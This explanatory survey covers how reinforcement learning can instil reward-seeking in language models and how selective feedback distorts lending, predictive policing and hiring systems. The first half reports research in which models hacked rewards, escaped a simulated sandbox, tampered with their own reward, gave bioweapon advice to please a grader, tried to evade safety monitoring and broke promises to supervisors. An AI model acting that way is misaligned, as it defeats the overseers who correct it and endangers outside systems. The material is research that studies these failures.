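When training Beam, Reflection used a judge model to look for hacks in solutions that had passed their tests. Reflection updated the judge's instructions whenever Beam found new hacks, and removed some tasks altogether. A solution that the judge flagged received the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. Under this rule, an honest success earns more than a detected hack. But on a task that the model can't solve honestly, a detected hack earns no less than a failed attempt of the same length, and an undetected hack still earns full reward.

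### Training on hackable environments on purpose

To find out what its filtering had prevented, Anthropic trained a model about the size of its Opus models on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. It then tested the model in simulations, some based on recent security incidents, in which another language model supplied the result of every action. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and other companies. It also tampered with its own reward, gave bioweapon-building advice to satisfy a grader, and tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

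*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's fuller account, adds that the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misaligned action would earn high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. The model misbehaved when doing so could earn reward, which suggests that training had strengthened a general tendency to seek reward as well as separate hacks.

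This distinction affects what gets locked in. A model can habitually skip difficult tests without reasoning about who scores its work, and the habit may continue after skipping is no longer rewarded. A *reward-seeking* model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so it may drop a particular hack as soon as it learns that the grader has changed. In that case, the tendency to please the grader persists while the specific behaviours change.

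### Does capability training increase reward-seeking?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward a feature $f$, such as a certain coding style, and the developer prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy produces $f$ rather than its opposite, minus how often the second copy does. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap.

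They applied the method to several checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The gap grew as training went on. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the figures:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
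|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the earlier one when it expected honesty to be rewarded. It could therefore have looked like the better model on an ordinary honesty test with an obvious grader.

Later checkpoints may simply have absorbed the invented documents more thoroughly. However, the gaps between authorities other than the grader, such as the user and the developer, stayed small and fairly flat throughout training, which is evidence against that explanation. The method also gave the expected result on models with known tendencies. GPT-OSS-120b's average gap rose from 33 points to 86 after it was trained to hack rewards, while the gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly.

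A test in December 2026 on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage of training, did not reproduce the increase. Both results can be right, because the models trained on different tasks and in different amounts. *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation with a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse. Training reinforces a habit suited to one kind of task only on that kind, but it can reinforce reasoning about what the grader wants on every kind. With enough variety, such reasoning becomes dominant even if it is very rare at the start. OpenAI's training tasks may have been diverse enough for this and Olmo's may not have been, but nobody has shown this by varying the diversity of tasks for a single model.

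Reward training did change a related behaviour in Olmo 3. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model mentions that it may be in a test. Of two versions with the same earlier training and data, the one with about three more weeks of reward training mentioned this roughly twice as often. Recognizing a test is different from acting to please its grader, so this finding neither confirms nor contradicts the December result.

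The o3 checkpoints also do not show how the released model behaves, because OpenAI trained it further. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning said the biggest question was how much later training had removed this tendency rather than masked it, and was confident that the tendency had not been removed completely. Højmark and colleagues also warn that reward-seeking may be hard to train away. A model that aims to behave well and one that seeks the grader's approval can act identically while a grader is present, so a penalty may only change the second model's beliefs about which behaviour is rewarded. Apollo Research has since introduced *trait selection decomposition*, which aims to identify the training pressures that make a trait more common so that developers can address them.

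### Good behaviour can persist too

OpenAI has tested whether the same process can entrench good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small share of invented conversations to an otherwise ordinary training mixture. Each conversation tested a trait such as honesty, openness to correction or concern for human welfare in a situation that made the trait hard to show. They compared the resulting models with others that had the same starting point and amount of reinforcement learning.

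The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, though this count doesn't show how large the improvements were. When the added conversations were only about health, behaviour also improved in other fields. When the researchers left out health and science, answers to health questions still improved.

The good behaviour was also harder to undo. Prompts to adopt a harmful character affected the model less than they did the comparison model, but it followed prompts for helpful health answers just as well. In another test, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. The model with beneficial-trait training got somewhat worse at health questions, but its behaviour in other fields declined far less than the comparison model's. However, the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning,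 and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of the resistance.

Making a trait persistent helps only if the trait is good, because a bad trait that developers strengthen could also become harder to correct. Openness to correction was one of the traits they trained, which may reduce this risk.

### Shaping which motives a model explores

Some researchers argue that developers should control which motives, as well as which actions, a model explores during training. A motive here is a feature of the model that influences its behaviour across many tasks, and the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. In Geodesic's model of motives, a tendency to help users and a tendency to satisfy graders can earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour when nobody is grading.

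Supporters see this as an opportunity. Training keeps pushing a model to find ways around a ban on a high-reward action, but there is little such pressure when developers favour one of several motives that earn the same reward, because the model loses nothing. Among equally rewarded motives, the one with an early lead wins, so a helpful motive that is already common when reward training begins should grow. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* therefore focuses on the state of a model just before heavy reward training. Inoculation prompting works during that training, by changing what a hack implies about the model that performs it.

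One objection is that honesty and reward-seeking may not earn equal reward. In an environment that rewards cheating, a reward-seeking model earns more than an honest one, and that advantage will eventually outweigh a gentle push towards honesty. Permission to cheat makes the rewards equal again only in environments that the developers know to be faulty.

Another proposal is to find the internal features that correspond to undesirable motives and stop training from strengthening them. If the reward strongly favours such a motive, training may produce the same behaviour through features that developers aren't monitoring. Monitoring the features without blocking them makes training less likely to teach the model to evade the monitor. If the features change sharply, developers can stop training, repair the environments and return to an earlier checkpoint.

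Critics also doubt that skills and motives separate cleanly. Labelling some tasks as skills training might keep bad motives from spreading, but it might also keep the skills from spreading. A capable model could also steer its exploration towards motives it already has. Experiments with inoculation prompting have not yet distinguished a change in motives from a change in the actions that the model associates with a prompt.

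### Why comparison runs matter

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how much a comparison run can change the interpretation of a result. Its researchers started with two models that already had character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. They trained copies of both on tasks that rewarded hacking and, for comparison, trained other copies on ordinary coding tasks. They then gave the models programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating.

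| Character training | Hacking after training that rewarded hacks | Hacking after ordinary coding training |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 52% | 0.5% |
| Rules grounded in values | 13% | 6.4% |

Almost all the hacking by the model with assigned rules came from the tasks that rewarded it. Ordinary coding training alone led the other model to hack about half as much as training with the faulty tasks did. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed all 13 percent to the faulty tasks.

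Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments compared the model with its earlier state and with public models, but not with a copy given equal training on repaired versions of the same environments. That comparison would have shown how much of the harm came from the faults and how much from additional reinforcement learning.

The causes of misbehaviour in released models are harder still to establish. Anthropic later assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, and looked for the origin of the models' biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real. It found no single cause in training, and such reasoning did not become more frequent during the reinforcement learning runs. In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and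 Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better environments explain the difference. In an experiment, adding more alignment environments reduced biased reasoning, which supports that explanation, but the newer models also differ from Mythos 5 in other ways.

The rollback of Mythos Preview also leaves unknown whether the notes to the reviewer would have persisted, because testing that would require continuing to train from the abandoned checkpoint. When developers discover a habit, they could train one copy of the model with the faulty reward, one with a neutral reward and one with a penalty, and compare them with a copy that returns to an earlier checkpoint. If the habit persisted under the neutral reward but did not come back after the rollback, past reward would be the likely cause. Each condition would need several runs, since chance can determine whether a rare behaviour becomes common,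 and every run is expensive for a leading model.

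## What deployed policing, lending and hiring systems show

A bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. This problem is called *selective feedback*. A system gets outcome data only for the people or places it selects, so its past choices determine what it can learn next. Courts have the same problem, because they can see whether someone reoffends only after releasing them. A bank can't go back and lend to the people it rejected, whereas a developer who finds bad behaviour in a language model can retrain it from an earlier checkpoint.

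### A lending error that never comes to light

Suppose a lender gains 10 on each repaid loan and loses 40 on each default. It breaks even at a default rate of 20 percent, where 0.8 × 10 equals 0.2 × 40, so it approves only groups with a lower estimated rate. The true default rate is 10 percent both for applicants with long credit histories and for those with short ones. But the lender's only data on short histories come from 20 loans in a town where a factory had just closed, and 6 of those borrowers defaulted.

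| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 10% | 10% |
| Lender's first estimate | 10% | 30% |
| Loans in the next year | 1,000 | 0 |
| Defaults in the next year | 100 | No data |
| Estimate after that year | 10% | 30% |

The estimate for short histories will stay at 30 percent however long the lender operates. If 1,000 such people apply each year, 900 who would have repaid go without a loan. The lender also loses money, since each of these loans would earn 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average. About 30 trial loans would probably be enough to show that lending to this group is profitable. If 3 of them defaulted, the estimate would fall to 9 out of 50, or 18 percent, and the lender would start approving the group.

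The lender's checks would not expose the error, because its predictions are exactly right for the people it approves. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly warns that a fairness check limited to accepted applicants misses disparities among rejected ones.

Real loan records have gaps of this kind. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Repayment is unknown for the 337,277 that LendingClub rejected. None of the 180,903 applications with credit scores below 660 led to a loan. Neither these records nor more from the same policy can show whether the cut-off was a mistake.

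Lenders often use *reject inference*, which estimates the missing outcomes for rejected applicants, for instance by extrapolating from accepted ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions. However, LendingClub had no accepted applicants with scores below 660 to compare with. A lender can learn directly whether people it would normally reject will repay by lending to them. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that an online lender that ordinarily approved about 44 percent of applications approved all of them for three weeks so that researchers could observe how everyone repaid.

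### Predictive policing in simulation

Selective feedback can also keep sending police to the same places. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol, and officers then add the crimes they find there to the records. Places with more recorded crime get more patrols, so recorded crime acts much like a reward, although the software doesn't train on one.

PredPol, one of the most widely used programs, borrowed its method from earthquake research. It predicts the crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ as

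$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i<t} \theta\omega\, e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate and each recorded crime, at time $t_i$, raises the prediction by an amount that fades like the risk of aftershocks.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied this algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Yet estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The researchers recorded where the algorithm would have sent patrols on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

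That disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap between the algorithm's predictions for targeted and untargeted areas then grew. Critics questioned the estimates of drug use, but HRDAG, the researchers' organisation, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result doesn't depend on them. The result does depend on the assumed 20 percent increase, and no patrols in Oakland followed these predictions.

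In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used an urn to explain the feedback loop. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

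If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this, and the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting records and luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

If the crime rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B's share of patrols approaches 100 percent with probability 1. Write $x$ for B's current share of the balls. The probability that the next new ball comes from B is

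$$\frac{0.11\,x}{0.11\,x + 0.10\,(1-x)}.$$

This is 52.4 percent when $x$ is 50 percent and 90.8 percent when $x$ is 90 percent, so it always pulls B's share slightly upwards. But the pull is so weak that early luck would matter much more, and the theorem is of little use for any realistic period. If both neighbourhoods start with equal records and nobody deletes any, the urn's average behaviour brings B's share to 90 percent only after B's records have grown about 30-billion-fold.

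The feedback loop is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. In a simulation based on two Oakland neighbourhoods, where each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing per round, the urn model eventually sent every patrol to the neighbourhood with more drug use. That neighbourhood should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, in proportion to its share of crime.

Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because people report crimes whether or not the officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the 10 and 11 percent example, B's share settles at 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4. That result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Where victims report less, an algorithm will find fewer hot spots regardless of the actual crime rate, as Akpinar and colleagues later found in a simulation of Bogotá.

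Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding records of discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. Suppose both neighbourhoods have a crime rate of 10 percent, but A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's leaves 9 in each, matching the equal crime rates. In simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the true ratio, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The correction can't help with a neighbourhood that gets no patrols, and it may fail if officers overlook crime more in some places than in others.

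Ordinary policing can have the same feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with simpler hot-spot maps, using Baltimore crime records and 300 simulated days. Both approaches developed bias through feedback. Overall, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five, but Semsar and colleagues conclude that it amplified bias faster, which could make it worse in the long run. However, one measure of bias, the gap in average police share between Black and White neighbourhoods, changed fastest under a hot-spot map with a one-month memory in five settings. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

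### What happened when police used the predictions

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, randomly assigned to come from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's maps and the analysts'. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

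This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did, but weak evidence about runaway feedback, because the algorithm used reports of burglary and car theft instead of arrests, and the trial alternated between two sources of maps for less than a year in each division. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue. The research came from PredPol's founders, as The Markup (2021) noted in its investigation of the software.

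Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found that the direction of feedback depends on the type of crime. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction changed the list of crimes that PredPol used. The software kept calculating target areas from the old list but stopped sending them to officers, which gave Jabri a comparison group with similar risk. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Software that learns from those crimes would therefore lower its prediction after a successful patrol, which works against a runaway loop of more patrols and higher predictions. Weaker evidence suggested that patrols increased recorded traffic offences, which would strengthen such a loop. Racial disparities in arrests also grew. For serious violent crime, this was because arrests of white people fell.

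Being on a list can affect a person's records too. In 2013, Chicago police piloted a list of people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The evaluation *Predictions put into practice* found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because some officers used it to look for suspects. If later versions of such a list learned from those arrests, the earlier list would have helped produce the evidence for its own predictions.

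The Markup obtained 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 police forces. The most heavily targeted areas had larger Black and Latino populations than the jurisdictions as a whole. But in the 11 forces that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the target areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. A feedback loop requires officers to act on the predictions, and almost no force would say how its officers had responded, so it is unclear from these data whether one occurred.

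The field studies support parts of the mechanism, especially that patrols change what police record, but none followed a system for years while measuring crime independently. Many early programs have since ended or changed, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), while similar predictions are now routine in police software. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) still lists feedback loops among the risks of mapping hot spots.

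### Hiring by past success, or with a bonus for uncertainty

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, so the company never learned how those people would have done in an interview.

The researchers trained a model on interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They then had two versions of it choose among applicants from January 2018 to April 2019. One version picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance, as they believe most commercial tools do. The other added an upper-confidence bonus and scored an applicant with characteristics $x$ as

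$$\hat p(x) + 1.96\,B(x),$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted chance and $B(x)$ is larger for applicants unlike those in the model's data. For example, an applicant with a predicted chance of 0.15 and a $B$ of 0.08 scores 0.31, and beats a more familiar applicant with a predicted chance of 0.20 and a $B$ of 0.02, who scores 0.24.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
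|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model using past success | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The models often chose people whom the company had never interviewed, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how many of them the company would have hired. They gave extra weight to interviewed applicants of types that a model would choose but recruiters rarely interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants of some type and the model would interview them all, each interviewed applicant counts as ten. This method is valid only if the recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data.

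Two other checks support the estimates to different degrees. Among applicants who were interviewed, those the models preferred were hired more often than those recruiters would have preferred. The second check relies on the company having assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. The strict recruiters' choices did no better in interviews, which suggests that recruiters could not spot hidden talent. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the exploring model were hired, against 6.3 percent of those with low scores, a difference within the margin of error.

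Exploration greatly increased diversity and still produced far better results than the recruiters. It did not produce better results than exploitation in these 16 months, and Li and colleagues found that neither model learned much from its new data. Both could learn only from applicants whom the real recruiters had also interviewed, a limit that a live trial would have avoided.

The effect of exploration was clearer in a simulation where the researchers raised the success rate of Black applicants step by step until every one of them would be hired. The exploring model soon chose Black applicants almost exclusively. The model that relied on past success took much longer to correct its error, but it was not locked in because it had kept interviewing a few Black applicants.

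Removing demographic data or imposing a quota did not have the same effect. Without data on race, ethnicity and gender, the exploring model still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, at 14 percent of its selections. When a quota made the past-success model match the make-up of the applicant pool, the estimated share hired fell to about 10 percent.

Both models predicted the company's own hiring decisions. If its interviewers were biased, that would be a reward error, and exploration would teach a model their bias more accurately. Data on later job performance, which covered fewer than 250 employees, gave no sign that the applicants the models rated highly did worse.

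Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using bandit methods to hire, but they cite a 2017 study of real workplaces by Conrad Miller, in which temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority employment. This suggests that, as in the London Underground strike, a period of forced exploration can change what people choose after the pressure ends.

### Who bears the cost when the trials are people

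In the lending example, 30 trial loans would probably correct the lender's error, but the lender doesn't know beforehand that it has made one. If the group's default rate really were 30 percent, the trial would cost the lender about 150 and leave about nine people with debts they could not repay. Even at the true rate of 10 percent, about three would default, and what the lender learned would benefit later applicants rather than them.

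A bonus for uncertainty also directs experiments at groups with little data, which are often groups that institutions have excluded. In hiring, this gives members of those groups a chance at a job, and most of the burden falls on the interviewers and on the applicants who lose a place. In lending, the loan can help or harm the borrower. In policing, exploration would send officers to neighbourhoods with few recorded crimes, where residents have not asked to take part. Lum and Isaac point out that heavy policing has been linked to worse mental and physical health, and that more contact with police creates more opportunities for violence.

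The main reply is that declining to experiment also harms people, although their losses go unrecorded. The lender in the example turns away 900 reliable borrowers every year to avoid a trial with a few defaults. In the National Academies' account, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe makes the related argument that police have always predicted where to patrol, often without data or transparency, so an algorithm should be compared with what they do now rather than with an absence of policing. He adds that over 90 percent of shooting victims in Philadelphia were non-white, so withdrawing patrols may also harm the communities that suffer from too many.

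Institutions can explore in ways that do less harm. A lender could offer smaller loans, forgive defaults within the trial, or lower its cut-off ten points at a time, much as a safe-exploration algorithm gradually expands the region it has certified as safe. Police can also learn about crime by surveying residents instead of sending patrols. The health survey used in the Oakland simulation exposed nobody to arrest, but it was national, so a city would need to run a local survey to compare its own neighbourhoods.
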